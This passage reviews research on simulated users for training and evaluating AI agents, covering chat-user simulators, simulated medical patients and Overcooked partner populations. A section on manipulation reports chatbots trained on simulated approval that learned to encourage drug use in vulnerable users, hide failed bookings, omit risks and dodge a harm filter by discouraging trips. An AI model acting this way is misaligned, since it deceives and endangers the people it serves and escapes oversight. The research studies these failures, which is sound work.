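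The assistant trained with the simple role-player scored almost as high as the one trained with the fine-tuned simulator when the role-player acted as the user, but 9.6 points lower when the fine-tuned simulator did. A developer who tests an assistant only with the simulated user it trained with would miss this weakness. When the fine-tuned simulator acted as the user, the assistant trained on real openings also fell further behind as the conversation went on.

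The scores still overstate how much people benefit. With the fine-tuned simulator, the judges scored the assistant trained with the simple role-player 12 points higher than the untrained one, but people had no preference between the two. The fine-tuned simulator may be easier to please than real people, or training may have taught the assistant what these judges like. The writing tasks also differed from the conversations in this test.

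The fine-tuned simulator sometimes repeats its previous message, much as the Overcooked clone kept walking into its partner. When this happened, the researchers had it try again with more randomness. The simulator had also learned only from conversations with older OpenAI models. As training changes the assistant, its conversations with the simulator may move into situations that the older conversations do not cover.

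### Training without a simulated user

Developers can avoid simulating users by training on recorded conversations, one reply at a time. The assistant reads a real conversation up to one of the user's messages and writes a reply, which the judges score. As with replayed pedestrians, the person's behavior is real but does not depend on what the agent does.

Suh and colleagues trained another copy of the assistant this way. It met 61.0% of the WildBench requirements, compared with 61.5% for the copy trained with the fine-tuned simulator, and the two were about even in direct comparison. It beat all the copies trained with role-players, so training with a poor simulator was worse than training without one.

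WildBench favors training on recordings because it also tests a single reply to a recorded conversation, so it cannot measure the benefit of a question that helps two turns later. In full conversations with the five simulators, the copy trained with the fine-tuned simulator scored 0.9 to 2.2 points higher than the copy trained on recordings. People did not compare these two copies, so it is unclear whether they would notice the benefit.

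### A simulator trained to be difficult

A simulator that has learned from open-ended chats struggles with the long instructions that a customer in τ-bench has to follow. *MIMESIS* describes a simulator of the same name that can play such customers as well as ordinary chat users. Its training has three stages:

1. It learns to predict the next human message from 21.2 million examples in 62 collections of conversations.
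2. It learns to write a private thought before each message, using 2,155 conversations in which users reported why they wrote something and what they thought of the reply. The assistant sees only the message.
3. It practices 24 tasks by reinforcement learning. In one of them, it plays a customer who shows one of 13 kinds of difficult behavior, such as judging answers by an unstated standard, adding requirements late or not answering a question. In a third of the examples, it plays an ordinary customer.

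GPT-5.6 identified the 13 behaviors in the conversations from the second stage. In the customer task, the reward for the simulator is

(2e + 1.5p + n + 0.5c) / 5

Here e measures whether the behavior appears, p whether it comes at a suitable moment, n whether the conversation sounds natural, and c whether the customer stays consistent with the scenario. Each is scored from 0 to 1, and a customer who scores 1 on the first three and 0 on consistency still receives a reward of 0.9. The paper acknowledges that a customer can break constraints and still receive a high reward.

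The simulator can also exaggerate a customer's traits. In one τ-bench task, the customer is a private person who wants a cheaper desk lamp. The real participant asked why the agent needed a name and ZIP code, then gave both. GPT-5.5 gave them as soon as the agent asked. The larger, 9-billion-parameter version of MIMESIS kept refusing and finally asked to be transferred.

The paper reports, however, that MIMESIS makes tasks about as hard on average as people do. An agent succeeded in 63.6% of τ-bench tasks with people as customers, and in 82.4% to 84.4% with GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. The calibration error, which compares success rates with simulated and real customers across levels of difficulty, was 0.188 for GPT-5.5 and 0.069 for MIMESIS.

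These comparisons may not be fair. The paper says its agent ran on GPT-5.5, but 63.6% is exactly the success rate that Zhou and colleagues found with people and an agent that ran on GPT-5.2. The paper uses other human results from that study, so it probably uses this one too. If so, some of the gap between people and leading models comes from the newer agent. MIMESIS would also be harder on agents than real customers are, because a better agent would have succeeded with it only as often as the older one did with people. When Zhou and colleagues tested people and simulators with the same agent, the highest success rate with any simulator was 77.8%.

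### Better agents, but only with simulators

The researchers then trained two otherwise identical copies of an agent with 8 billion parameters, one with MIMESIS as the user and the other with GPT-5.5. They tested both in eight environments, including travel planning, customer service and persuasion, with nine simulators not used in training.

The agent trained with MIMESIS had a higher average score with all nine language models, by 1.5 to 4.6 points. The mean over the nine rose from 26.10 to 29.54. No people took part in these tests, and *MIMESIS* states that transfer to human users "remains untested." The nine models may also share the same unrealistic habits, which would make their agreement weaker evidence.

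The averages are hard to interpret because the environments use different scales and a plain average of the published scores does not reproduce them. The agent trained with MIMESIS also ranks better when each environment counts equally, so the direction of the result does not depend on the scales. But the gains are uneven. In the customer-service environment, the average score across the nine simulators rose only from 14.1 to 15.6, and with four of them the score did not rise. The researchers had compared MIMESIS with real people on this kind of task.

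A further method uses the simulated user's private thoughts. After a conversation, a coaching model reads the thoughts and writes a note on how each reply could have been better. A copy of the agent then reads the note and recalculates how likely it would have been to write each word of the original reply. If the note makes a word r times as likely, that word gets a weight of

r⁵ / (1 + r⁵)

in an additional training step. A word that becomes twice as likely gets a weight of 0.97, and one that becomes half as likely gets 0.03. The agent therefore learns which parts of a reply to keep, whereas a score for the whole conversation treats all of them alike. Coaching raised the mean score from 29.54 to 31.09. But a simulated user's thoughts are only a language model's guess at what a person might think, so coaching can also reinforce the simulator's mistakes.

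### When the simulated user gives the grade

In the experiments by Suh and colleagues, the simulator plays the user and other models grade the assistant. *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (Naous, Boutilier and colleagues, 2026) gives both jobs to the simulator. Before writing each message, the simulator privately evaluates the assistant's last reply. The evaluation includes a thought, a rating from 1 to 5 and a critical, approving or neutral reaction.

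WildChat does not record what users thought, so Gemini 3.1 Pro inferred an evaluation for each reply. It classified 84.6% of reactions as neutral, 14.2% as critical and only 1.3% as approving. By contrast, role-playing users gave only positive feedback in almost all the conversations that Wang, Geng and colleagues studied.

The researchers trained an assistant with 1.5 billion parameters using several simulators with 4 billion parameters. All conversations began with a real user's message. Computation is in units of 10¹⁹ arithmetic operations.

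| Simulator | Source of the rating | WildBench requirements met | Computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained assistant) | – | 28.8% | – |
| Role-playing | Separate judge | 39.8% | 5.26 |
| Role-playing | Simulator | 40.5% | 2.10 |
| Fine-tuned | Separate judge | 40.6% | 5.29 |
| Fine-tuned with evaluations | Separate judge | 41.1% | 5.48 |
| Fine-tuned with evaluations | Simulator | 41.4% | 2.45 |

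The clearest benefit was that removing the separate judge cut computation by more than half. In Naous and colleagues' experiment, every simulator raised the assistant's score by at least 11 points, and the results differed by less than 2 points between simulators. Suh and colleagues started with the same assistant and found a gap of 5.1 points between a role-player with real openings and a fine-tuned simulator. The two studies used different judges and simulators of different sizes, and Naous and colleagues rewarded every turn instead of the whole conversation. Any of these differences could explain why the choice of simulator mattered less in their experiment.

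Even the new simulator's small advantage may have another cause. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the evaluations the simulator learned from and also judged the final test, so the simulator may have passed Gemini's preferences on to the assistant.

Naous and colleagues compared the simulators' ratings with people's ratings of 909 conversations about math tutoring and writing documents. The correlation was 0.38 for the new simulator and 0.24 for a role-player of the same size, where 1 would mean identical rankings. For document writing alone, the correlations were 0.27 and 0.07. When agreement is this weak, an assistant can raise its score in many ways without pleasing people. Training tends to select the ways that the simulator overrates, as in the example of the ten equally good habits.

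### Learning to manipulate the user

An assistant can also raise its rating by changing the opinions of the user who gives it. One environment in *MIMESIS* rewards the agent when a simulated user changes their opinion. Training with MIMESIS instead of GPT-5.5 increased this reward with all eight simulators that played the user, from 34.6 to 43.7 on average. A ninth, Claude Opus 5, refused to take part. The agent earns the reward whether its argument is sound or misleading, and *MIMESIS* warns that optimizing such rewards can favor manipulation.

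Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, designed conditions that would reward manipulation. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a chatbot that had already received safety training. In each round, it had conversations of one or two exchanges with simulated users, and a language model scored how much each user would approve of the replies. Training then made the most popular kinds of reply more likely and the least popular kinds less likely.

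| Setting | What earned approval | What the chatbot learned |
|---|---|---|
| Talking about personal problems | Supporting a harmful wish, such as returning to drugs | To encourage the user |
| Booking a trip when the booking tool fails | Not mentioning the error, which the user cannot see | To claim success or talk the user out of the trip |
| Advising someone who is unsure about a harmful step, such as trying smoking | The user taking the step and enjoying it | To leave out the risks |
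| Discussing politics | Agreeing with the user | To agree even with extreme views |

These habits appeared within a few rounds. Similar ones appeared in Gemma 2 models with up to 27 billion parameters.

Not everyone who talks about a drug problem probably wants encouragement to use drugs, so Williams and colleagues repeated the first setting with two kinds of user. Vulnerable users had a background that suggested they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot, and they approved of encouragement. The others had an independent character and preferred sound advice. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable, the chatbot learned to encourage harmful behavior in them while advising everyone else appropriately. This happened even when the vulnerable users' backgrounds did not call them gullible.

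An agent gains most by treating people differently when they respond differently to the same behavior. Suppose 2% of a chatbot's users are vulnerable and approve only of encouragement, while the rest approve only of sound advice. A chatbot that treats everyone alike can please at most 98% of users, but one that recognizes the vulnerable users can please everyone. Similarly, a robot that can tell who will yield at a doorway gains by pushing past only those people.

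Targeting also makes the problem hard to detect, because standard tests of toxicity and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) do not contain the cues that trigger the harmful replies. The chatbot trained with 2% vulnerable users scored the same on these tests as it had before training.

The researchers tried two remedies. They first mixed in ordinary safety examples, up to three-quarters of the training data. This hardly reduced the harmful behavior but improved the chatbot's scores on the standard tests. They then had GPT-4o-mini remove harmful conversations before each update. This helped in some settings, but the chatbot could still learn harmful habits from borderline conversations that passed the filter. In the booking task, the filter stopped the chatbot from lying about the booking, but the chatbot learned to discourage users from making the trip instead, for example by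 raising doubts about the weather.

### The objection that the approval was invented

The researchers' prompts made the simulated users approve of harmful replies. In the setting about harmful first steps, the researchers also decided that users would enjoy the result, though they call this assumption unrealistic. A critic could say that the chatbot merely learned what its designers chose to reward, and that real users would have objected.

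Williams and colleagues accept that the feedback does not represent real users in every setting, but argue that a minority of users could plausibly give it, and that a minority is enough. People may reward a chatbot for confirming their views, or approve of advice before they feel its effects. They also cannot see everything a chatbot does, so anyone could thank it for a booking that does not exist. Testing this directly would mean repeatedly exposing real people to an increasingly manipulative chatbot, which would be expensive and ethically doubtful. Instead, they cite a 2024 study by Wen and colleagues, in which training on annotators' feedback taught models to mislead the real people who judged their answers.

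The reply is convincing that an assistant can learn through training to manipulate the users who reward it, even when they are rare, if something in their messages identifies them. But the experiment cannot show how many real users would reward manipulation, or whether their messages would identify them as clearly as the simulated users' messages did. Wen and colleagues studied factual and programming questions, so their result supports the claim about deception better than the claim about targeting vulnerable people.

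An inaccurate simulator can therefore undermine safety in two ways. If simulated users approve of flattery more often than real people do, the assistant can learn a manipulative habit that real users would never have rewarded. If none of the simulated users are vulnerable, the assistant has no reason to learn such a habit in simulation, but the developer also cannot find out what would happen if it were later trained on real users' approval.

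Later work has tried to keep the user's approval from being the only measure of success. Naous and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Abdulhai and colleagues, who used a separate language model to score each turn to reduce deception. Suh and colleagues averaged two judges' scores in training and used three other judges for WildBench, so that an assistant could not succeed there just by suiting its training judges. Training has no such outside check when a simulator's own rating is the only reward, as in the cheapest set-up that Naous and colleagues tested.

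## Simulated patients in medical conversation

A medical chatbot has only the patient's written messages to work with, whereas a care robot can measure where the patient's arm is. Developers simulate a patient for a chatbot by giving a language model medical facts and instructions about how freely to reveal them.

### From a medical record to a patient

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *GPAGENTBENCH-2K*, built simulated patients from 2,428 records of real visits to general practitioners. A language model sorted each record into fields for symptoms, medical history, examination findings and test results, and the researchers removed the diagnosis. Another model, GPT-4o-mini, plays the patient, and the agent plays the doctor. The agent starts with the patient's main complaint and has ten turns to ask questions, examine the patient, order tests, and either diagnose and treat the problem or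 refer the patient to a specialist.

The record supplies the facts, and a persona affects how the patient tells them. Each persona combines one of six temperaments (such as impatient, distrustful or inclined to play symptoms down) with a level of language skill, good or poor recall, and a degree of confusion, for 108 possible combinations. A patient with poor recall may leave out an important part of their history until the agent asks a specific question. The agent has to ask questions even when the persona isn't difficult, because each record contains an average of 4.9 symptoms but the main complaint mentions only 2.2 of them on average.

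A language model playing a patient tends to reveal too much unless it is told what to hold back. In *From Dialogue to Diagnostic Hypotheses*, Mohammadi, Akrami Shamsabadi and colleagues (2026) had two psychology experts interview simulated psychiatric patients. When the model received only the case and an instruction to play the patient, the experts flagged excessive disclosure in 11 of 30 interviews. The researchers then gave each fact a disclosure level, which determined whether the patient could volunteer it, mention it when the topic came up, reveal it only in answer to a direct question, or withhold it at first because it was sensitive. Excessive disclosure fell to 3 of 30 interviews, and artificial language fell from 12 to 2. The researchers also added a personality and a social background to the patient profiles, so the disclosure levels may not explain all of the improvement.

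A simulated patient's mood can change during the conversation. In *Assessing Risks of Large Language Models in Mental Health Support*, Steenstra, Pedrelli and colleagues (2026) simulated 15 people with alcohol use disorder to test AI therapists. Each patient has scores from 1 to 5 for ten psychological states, including hopelessness and craving. After every message from the therapist, the model simulating the patient interprets the message from the patient's point of view, updates the scores, writes down a reason, chooses a way of coping and then replies. If the therapist suggests giving up alcohol completely, a patient who believes they are beyond help may see this as an impossible demand. Their hopelessness might rise from 4 to 5, and they might change the subject.

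Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Prompt*, argue that written instructions are too coarse to set how severe a memory or attention problem should be. They instead alter the model's internal activity as it writes. They first compute the average difference, v, between the model's activity for impaired and healthy patients. For each token, they then change the activity h to

h′ = h + z × v

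where z is 1 with probability s and 0 otherwise. With s = 0.3, the change affects about three tokens in ten, and a higher s makes the impairment more severe. The researchers caution that s does not correspond directly to a clinical score. Because real recordings are scarce, a language model also wrote the examples of impaired speech. The method therefore gives fine control over a language model's idea of memory loss, which may differ from the real condition.

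### Checking patients against records, clinicians and actors

Chen and colleagues had two senior physicians read 32 conversations, half with an ordinary patient persona and half with a forgetful or confused one. The physicians judged 96.9% of the patient's turns consistent with the record and 93.8% realistic, and found that the patient kept to the persona in 87.5% of conversations. These percentages match 31, 30 and 28 out of 32, so the first two may also be percentages of conversations rather than turns.

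A medical record is a good reference for facts, since it can expose an invented allergy. But it contains what a doctor wrote down, so it doesn't show exactly what the patient said, in what order, or after how many questions. Physicians judged realism by their own impression of whether a real patient could plausibly have said each turn. A simulated patient who lists every symptom in the first message could pass this test, because some real patients do. The audit did not compare how often simulated and real patients leave something out.

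Steenstra and colleagues also relied on clinicians' impressions. Six professionals and three graduate students rated the realism of 30 transcripts of first therapy sessions at an average of 3.77 out of 5, where 3 was neutral. The lowest rating, 3.47, was for whether the patient could be mistaken for a real one. Some evaluators found the language too theatrical or too clinical, and one compared it to "a dramatic Disney movie." Others noticed patients who were supposedly ready to change but sounded hopeless. The evaluators could read each patient's persona and private reasoning, which may have made the behavior seem more coherent than it would to a therapist who sees only the messages.

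The simulated patients also filled in clinical questionnaires. Their answers closely matched their assigned levels of hopelessness (a correlation of 0.97) but matched their assigned negative beliefs about themselves less well (0.61). The prompt already contained these levels, so the test shows that the model can turn a stated level of hopelessness into suitable answers, but not that a real person's hopelessness would change in the same way during therapy. This matters because the researchers use the changing scores to look for harm by AI therapists, along with events that a language model invents between sessions, such as a relapse or a suicide attempt. The evaluators found these events believable, but their ratings don't measure how often such events would follow real sessions.

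Medical schools also hire actors to play patients, and records of their conversations can be compared with those of simulated patients. In *Human-Likeness is Multi-Dimensional*, Hosseinpourkhoshkbari, Huang and colleagues (2026) used transcripts of 21 interviews about breathing problems. They extracted the details of each case, gave them to ten language models, and had each model answer the questions the doctor had asked the actor.

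The actors used an average of 12.9 words per turn. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash were close to this, but three models used more than 35 words and a fourth, Mixtral, almost 90. All ten models used fewer interjections and fillers than the actors and gave answers closer in meaning to the question. They also sounded neutral about 18 percentage points less often, and expressed more fear, disgust and sadness. A program classified the emotions, and the researchers did not check its results against human judgment. It might, for example, have counted a plain description of green phlegm as disgust.

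This comparison measures behavior directly, but the doctor's questions are fixed, like the paths of replayed pedestrians. The doctor asks about smoking even if the simulated patient has already mentioned it, so the study can't show how a talkative patient would change the interview. Actors also don't have the illness they portray, so they don't have to worry about a diagnosis or decide which of their own sensations to mention. Hosseinpourkhoshkbari and colleagues used actors because privacy rules often make conversations with real patients unavailable, and they don't treat the actors as a perfect standard.

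### Medical decisions by members of the public

Bean, Payne and colleagues, in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026), tested how well people use a chatbot's medical knowledge. They gave 1,298 adults in the United Kingdom descriptions of everyday medical situations, such as a sudden severe headache during a night out. For each situation, participants chose one of five courses of action, from staying at home to calling an ambulance, and named the conditions they had considered. Doctors had already agreed on the right action and listed the relevant conditions.

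Participants used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or whatever they would normally use at home, which was mostly a search engine or a trusted website. The researchers also gave the scenarios directly to the three models, and later repeated the experiment with simulated patients in place of the participants.

| Who answered | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right action |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 94.9% | 56.3% |
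| Simulated patient using a model | 60.7% | 57.3% |
| Person using a model | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |

People who used a model chose the right action about as often as people who did not, but were less likely to name a relevant condition.

The models mentioned a relevant condition in 66% to 73% of conversations with participants, far less often than when they read the whole scenario. The researchers read 30 conversations closely and found that the participant's first message was incomplete in 16. In seven of these, the participant added symptoms later, either in answer to a question or unprompted. In one conversation about gallstones, the participant never said where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came. Two other people described the same terrible headache, stiff neck and sensitivity to light, but only one said that it had come on suddenly. GPT-4o told that person to seek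 emergency care and told the other to lie down in a dark room. These were symptoms of bleeding around the brain, so the advice to lie down was dangerous, and the missing detail does not fully excuse it.

An even larger loss came after the models had mentioned a relevant condition, because participants often left it out of their answers. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were relevant. Of the conditions participants named in their answers, 38.7% were relevant, so they picked out the good suggestions only slightly better than chance. Part of the problem was the models' output, since people without medical training had to choose from a list that was mostly wrong.

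### Whether simulated patients predicted the results

Bean and colleagues used GPT-4o to play all the simulated patients in their experiment. They told it in the prompt that it had no medical knowledge and should use everyday language, invent no symptoms and keep its messages fairly short. It had no persona that would make it forget or withhold anything. Each of the three assistants had ten conversations about each of the ten scenarios, for a total of 300.

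The simulated patients reproduced more than half of the drop in naming relevant conditions, but how often they named one in a given scenario had no detectable relationship to how often people did. Their success at choosing the right action was weakly related to people's. In scenarios where simulated patients did 30 percentage points better, people did only 6 to 10 points better, depending on the assistant.

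A weak relationship of this kind could arise even if simulated patients ranked the scenarios in the same order as people, because their success rates could be more spread out. In 26 of the 30 combinations of scenario and assistant, either all ten simulated patients chose the right action or none did. If their success rates ran from 0 to 100% while people's ran from 20% to 70%, a 30-point difference between two scenarios for simulated patients would correspond to only about 15 points for people. The estimates are also imprecise, with only ten scenarios per assistant. But the lack of variation among simulated patients is still a fault, because it hides how differently people handle the same situation.

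The experiment tested one simple kind of simulated patient. Simulated patients with personas or disclosure levels might predict human results better, but this would need to be tested in a similar comparison with human participants. The assistants date from 2024, and newer ones may ask better questions. The human participants also acted out a written scenario without feeling ill. In an announcement by the University of Oxford (2026), senior author Adam Mahdi likened testing medical AI with diverse, real users to running clinical trials for new medicines.

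In a study by Mohammadi and colleagues, results with simulated patients partly predicted results with people. The study compared a plainly prompted interviewer with one that could take notes and consult clinical guidance. With simulated patients, experts rated the second interviewer 0.25 points higher on a five-point scale, mainly for rapport and the flow of conversation. With 101 human volunteers, it still did better on both, but its overall lead was only 0.08 points. Its questions about possible diagnoses, which had been about as good as the plain interviewer's in the simulated interviews, were slightly worse with people. The volunteers were not a sample of psychiatric patients, and the experts proposed no diagnosis for 58 of them, so differences between the simulated patients and the volunteers may explain part of the change.

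### Patient behaviors that shape an agent's habits

How often simulated patients leave out symptoms can determine whether an agent learns to ask about them. Suppose the agent loses 1 point of reward for asking a question, because it prolongs the conversation, and 20 points for missing an emergency. If 2% of simulated patients leave the crucial symptom out of their first message, an agent that answers immediately loses an average of 0.4 points, so it learns not to ask. If 30% of real patients leave it out, answering immediately would lose an average of 6 points. Asking would reduce that loss to 4 points, even if it revealed the symptom only half the time.

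The reason for an omission also matters. In Chen and colleagues' simulator, personas leave out information because they are forgetful or confused. Bean and colleagues' participants had just read about the symptoms, so many probably left out details because they didn't know which ones were important. A simulated patient who forgets at random would rarely omit the detail that distinguishes a harmless headache from an emergency. An agent trained with such patients might learn to ask more questions without learning which ones to ask.

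A doctor agent can ask too many questions. Chen and colleagues also tested DoctorAgent-RL, a model trained in an environment where it could only ask questions and make a diagnosis. In their environment, where it could also order tests and examine the patient, it spent 36.7% of its turns repeating questions. They think it was compensating for never having learned to gather evidence in other ways. A simulated patient who became annoyed and left could discourage this repetition.

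A simulated patient who misunderstands or ignores advice can affect what an agent learns only if the simulation continues after the advice and the reward depends on what the patient does. In Chen and colleagues' environment, the episode ends when the agent treats or refers the patient. Training a 7-billion-parameter model there raised its rate of correct diagnoses from 40.4% to 52.2% and reduced the share of necessary referrals it missed from 89.6% to 82.1%. But the agent earns the same reward whether or not the patient would understand the plan, so the reward does not encourage it to explain the plan clearly or check that the patient will follow it.

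If the reward instead depended on the patient's final decision, the agent could learn to give one clear recommendation rather than a list. It would learn this only if the simulated patients chose as poorly from lists as Bean and colleagues' participants did. If they always picked the right suggestion, a confusing list would earn the same reward as a clear recommendation.

A patient's mood can lead them to like responses that don't help them. Some of Steenstra and colleagues' evaluators noticed sessions in which the AI therapist kept echoing the patient's despair without challenging it. In one, the simulated patient privately described this as validating but also as confirming that things were hopeless. An agent rewarded for the patient's satisfaction could learn to do the same. Scoring hopelessness separately could discourage this if the simulated patient's hopelessness responds to the therapist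 as a real patient's would.

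## Training with varied partners and updating the model from real encounters

A developer can rarely tell in advance which error in a human model will matter, so one option is to train the agent with many different partners to make it depend less on any single model. The agent can also adjust to each person during use, or the developer can refit the human model to how people behave with the trained agent.

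### Populations of self-play partners

Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021), in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, trained an Overcooked agent with no recordings of people. They began with 32 self-play agents that differed only in their random starting values. Agents trained separately may settle on different customs, such as whether two cooks who meet head-on both pass on the left or both on the right. The researchers saved each agent untrained, at half its final reward and fully trained, which gave 96 partners of varying skill. They then trained a new agent as the best response to all 96 partners, which were frozen and so could not adapt to it.

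The agent did much better when its training included less skilled partners as well as fully trained ones. Playing with a model trained to imitate human players, the agent and its partner made 10.6 deliveries per game, compared with 4.7 when the agent had trained only with fully trained partners. With an untrained partner, they made 8.6 deliveries, compared with 1.0.

In a study with 114 people, this agent scored significantly higher than one trained with a human clone, and people preferred it. This is evidence against the need for a faithful human model, but the comparison was weak because the clone had learned from only half of the five games recorded per kitchen, whereas Carroll and colleagues had recorded 12 to 17.

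### Partners who want something else

These partners differ in customs and skill, but all of them learned by pursuing the game's official reward. Yu, Gao and colleagues (2023) objected in *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* that people often don't pursue that reward. In one of their kitchens, three onions or three tomatoes make a soup, but tomatoes take longer to fetch. The self-play partners all learned to cook only onions, and so did the agent trained with them. When a person started a tomato soup, the agent added onions, which made the soup worthless.

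Yu and colleagues therefore gave some partners a private reward:

private reward = w₁ × event₁ + w₂ × event₂ + …

The events include picking up an ingredient and delivering a soup, and the weights w are random. For example, a partner with a large positive weight for handling tomatoes may learn to focus on tomatoes. Each such partner trains alongside a second agent that pursues the official reward. Because different weights often produce the same behavior, the researchers kept the partners whose event counts differed most. Of the final 36 partners, half had private rewards and half had the official one.

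The researchers proved that a suitable private reward can produce any fixed way of playing. The proof doesn't cover people who adapt to the agent, and it doesn't show that random weights on a short list of events will produce a particular person's habits.

With a scripted partner that only put tomatoes in the pot, the new agent scored 278, while agents trained with three other populations scored 16 to 23. With the human clones from the original Overcooked study, it scored about the same as the best of those agents in two of three kitchens. Yu and colleagues found that the clones reproduced only a narrow part of human play, so a developer who tested only with them would have seen little reason to add partners with other preferences.

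The researchers then recruited 60 people and divided them into five groups, with one kitchen each. In the kitchen with distant tomatoes, the new agent correctly added tomatoes to a tomato soup 1.41 times on average, and the other agents never did. In another kitchen, it scored 383, compared with 317 to 324 for the others, largely because it also used a middle pot that they tended to ignore. That gain has little to do with people's preferences. Practice with unusual partners probably also taught the agent to handle more situations.

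Someone still has to write the list of events, and this list cannot express some preferences, such as a cook's dislike of being crowded.

### Differences that matter to the agent

Two partners can behave differently without requiring anything different from the agent. In *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration*, Sarkar, Shih and Sadigh (2023) give the example of two pairs of cooks who divide the work in the same way but walk different routes. The researchers therefore looked for partners who do well with a copy of themselves but badly with the partners already in the population.

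This search can reward sabotage. A partner may learn to put a plate in an odd place at the start of a game and then do nothing unless the other cook responds as the partner's copy would. To discourage this, Sarkar and colleagues started some practice games with a mixture of the two pairings and then switched to the partner's copy without notice, so a partner that had begun to sabotage the game lost reward.

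The resulting agent scored 3.68 on average when it played with 25 people in the Coordination Ring kitchen. An agent trained without the safeguard scored 2.48, a self-play agent 2.08 and an expert human partner 3.25. The population contained eight ways of playing, but 20 of the 25 people mostly followed the first, which came from ordinary self-play. Three of the eight almost never matched what people did. A search for incompatible partners can therefore train an agent partly on behavior that people rarely show.

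A newer approach uses a language model to generate the partners. *PopGen* (Teiletche, Ryu and colleagues, 2026) has the model describe distinct ways of playing and write a program for each. In tests with scripted partners it had not trained with, the agent's average Overcooked score with the partner it handled worst was 31, compared with 0 to 11 for agents trained with older populations. That score varied widely, with a standard deviation of 45 across five training runs. The language model also selects which descriptions to keep, so the population may reflect the same mistaken ideas about people that make simulated chat users too polite.

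### Searching for difficult partners

A large population contains many partners that an agent already handles well. Chaudhary, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Human-AI Coordination through Online Adversarial Training and Generative Models*, directed training toward the others. They first trained a neural network to imitate 100,000 games between simulated cooks. This network turns a code of 16 numbers into a way of playing. They then froze it and trained a second program, the adversary, to choose codes that produce a high regret:

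regret = partner's score with its own copy − partner's score with the agent

A partner who stands in a corner scores 0 with its copy and perhaps 0 with the agent, so the regret is 0. A partner who scores 200 with its copy but 80 with the agent has a regret of 120. The adversary therefore tends to choose competent partners whom the agent doesn't yet work well with. When the researchers had it minimize only the team's score, it mostly chose partners who hardly cooperated, including one who stood in a corner.

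Forty people each played six rounds, one with each of six agents. In a complex kitchen where players could cook with onions or tomatoes, the new agent scored 38% higher than the best earlier method, which used a similar network but chose codes at random. In the Counter Circuit kitchen, their scores did not differ significantly. Chaudhary and colleagues think both were close to the best possible score there.

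The statistical tests probably overstate the certainty of the improvement. One comparison in the complex kitchen has a p-value of about 10⁻¹⁸⁰, which is hardly plausible if each of 40 people counts as one observation, so the test may have counted many related observations from each person. Another limitation is that the frozen network learned only from simulated cooks. It can combine their habits in new ways, but the adversary cannot find a human habit that the network cannot produce.

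### Varying the kitchens as well

Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, varied both the partners and the kitchens. They trained six partners by self-play in randomly generated kitchens and saved each at an early, middle and late stage of training. They then trained a new agent with these partners, also in generated kitchens. The agent also had to predict the next state of the game, which requires anticipating what the partner will do.

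In November 2026, they reported a test with 73 people. Each person played one game with each of six agents, in either the Coordination Ring or the Counter Circuit kitchen. The new agent's average score was significantly higher than that of each of the other five, even though it had never trained in these two kitchens and four of the others had. People also rated it as more adaptable, less frustrating and less likely to get in their way. The study did not include the agent from the 2025 experiment, so it is unclear which of the two works better with people.

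Varied kitchens and the prediction task are more likely causes of the result than more varied partners. This fits what Gessler and colleagues found, that Overcooked agents fail mostly because they meet unfamiliar situations. More varied partners probably don't explain the result, because the new population scored 0.30 on a measure of how differently partners act in the same situation, about the same as one built by the method of Strouse and colleagues (0.31). A population built by the method of Sarkar and colleagues scored 0.43, yet its agent did worse with people.

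Partner variety still helped in a simpler game, in which two players must meet at the same goal. When tested on new goal positions with new partners, an agent that had trained on varied goals but only with copies of itself scored about half as much as one that had also trained with varied partners.

Populations like these need no recordings of people, but the developer has to choose what varies and by how much. The mix of partners doesn't match how common each kind of person is, because nobody has counted. None of the partners learn during the encounter, as some people would, because their networks are frozen. An accurate mix matters less if the agent can recognize what kind of partner it has. In one situation in Coordination Ring, the agent that Zhang and colleagues trained usually put an onion in the nearest pot when its partner was skilled. With an unskilled partner, it more often walked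 to a pot that needed one more onion, so that at least one soup would start cooking.

### Adjusting to a patient during use

The Overcooked agent makes this adjustment using its memory of the current game, without further training. In *Learning Representations that Enable Generalization in Assistive Tasks*, He, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022) went further and retrained part of a care robot's network for each new patient. Their method, PALM, also appeared in the RIGID comparison. As in that comparison, the robot's main task is to scratch an itch on a simulated patient's arm without being told where the itch is.

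PALM has three connected parts:

- One network reads the last four time steps, including the patient's movements, and compresses them into four numbers that describe the patient.
- A second network uses these numbers to predict the patient's next movement. Errors in the prediction train both networks, so the four numbers come to contain information about how this patient behaves.
- The policy combines the four numbers with the robot's current observation and chooses the robot's next movement.

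During training, the policy also learns by imitating robots that know where the itch is. With a new patient, the robot has no such help and cannot calculate its reward, but it can observe how the patient moves. After 25 attempts, or 150 seconds of interaction, PALM compares its predictions with the patient's actual movements and makes one to five small corrections to the first two networks, leaving the policy unchanged.

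To create unfamiliar patients, the researchers divided the patient's arm into four areas. They trained the robot with patients who itched in three of them and tested it with patients who itched in the fourth. The test had three versions, with itches along a line, itches anywhere on the arm, and itches anywhere on the arm of patients who also differed in how much they moved. In a simpler task, a robot arm pushed a point representing a person toward a hidden target, which the robot had to infer from how the person pushed back.

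The table gives the reward as a share of what a robot that knows the hidden information would earn.

| Task | Familiar people | Unfamiliar, before correction | Unfamiliar, after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden target | 0.72 | 0.38 | 0.43 |
| Itches along a line | 0.75 | 0.48 | 0.51 |
| Itches anywhere | 0.58 | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| Itches anywhere, varied activity | 0.34 | 0.26 | 0.29 |

The correction helped a little in every test, but in the first three the gain was smaller than the variation between training runs. PALM had most of its advantage before the correction. In the test with itches along a line, for example, a robot with a memory but no separate description of the patient scored 0.25, while PALM scored 0.50 with or without the prediction task, so prediction does not explain that lead. Prediction helped more in the hidden-target task, where removing it lowered the score from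 0.38 to 0.30.

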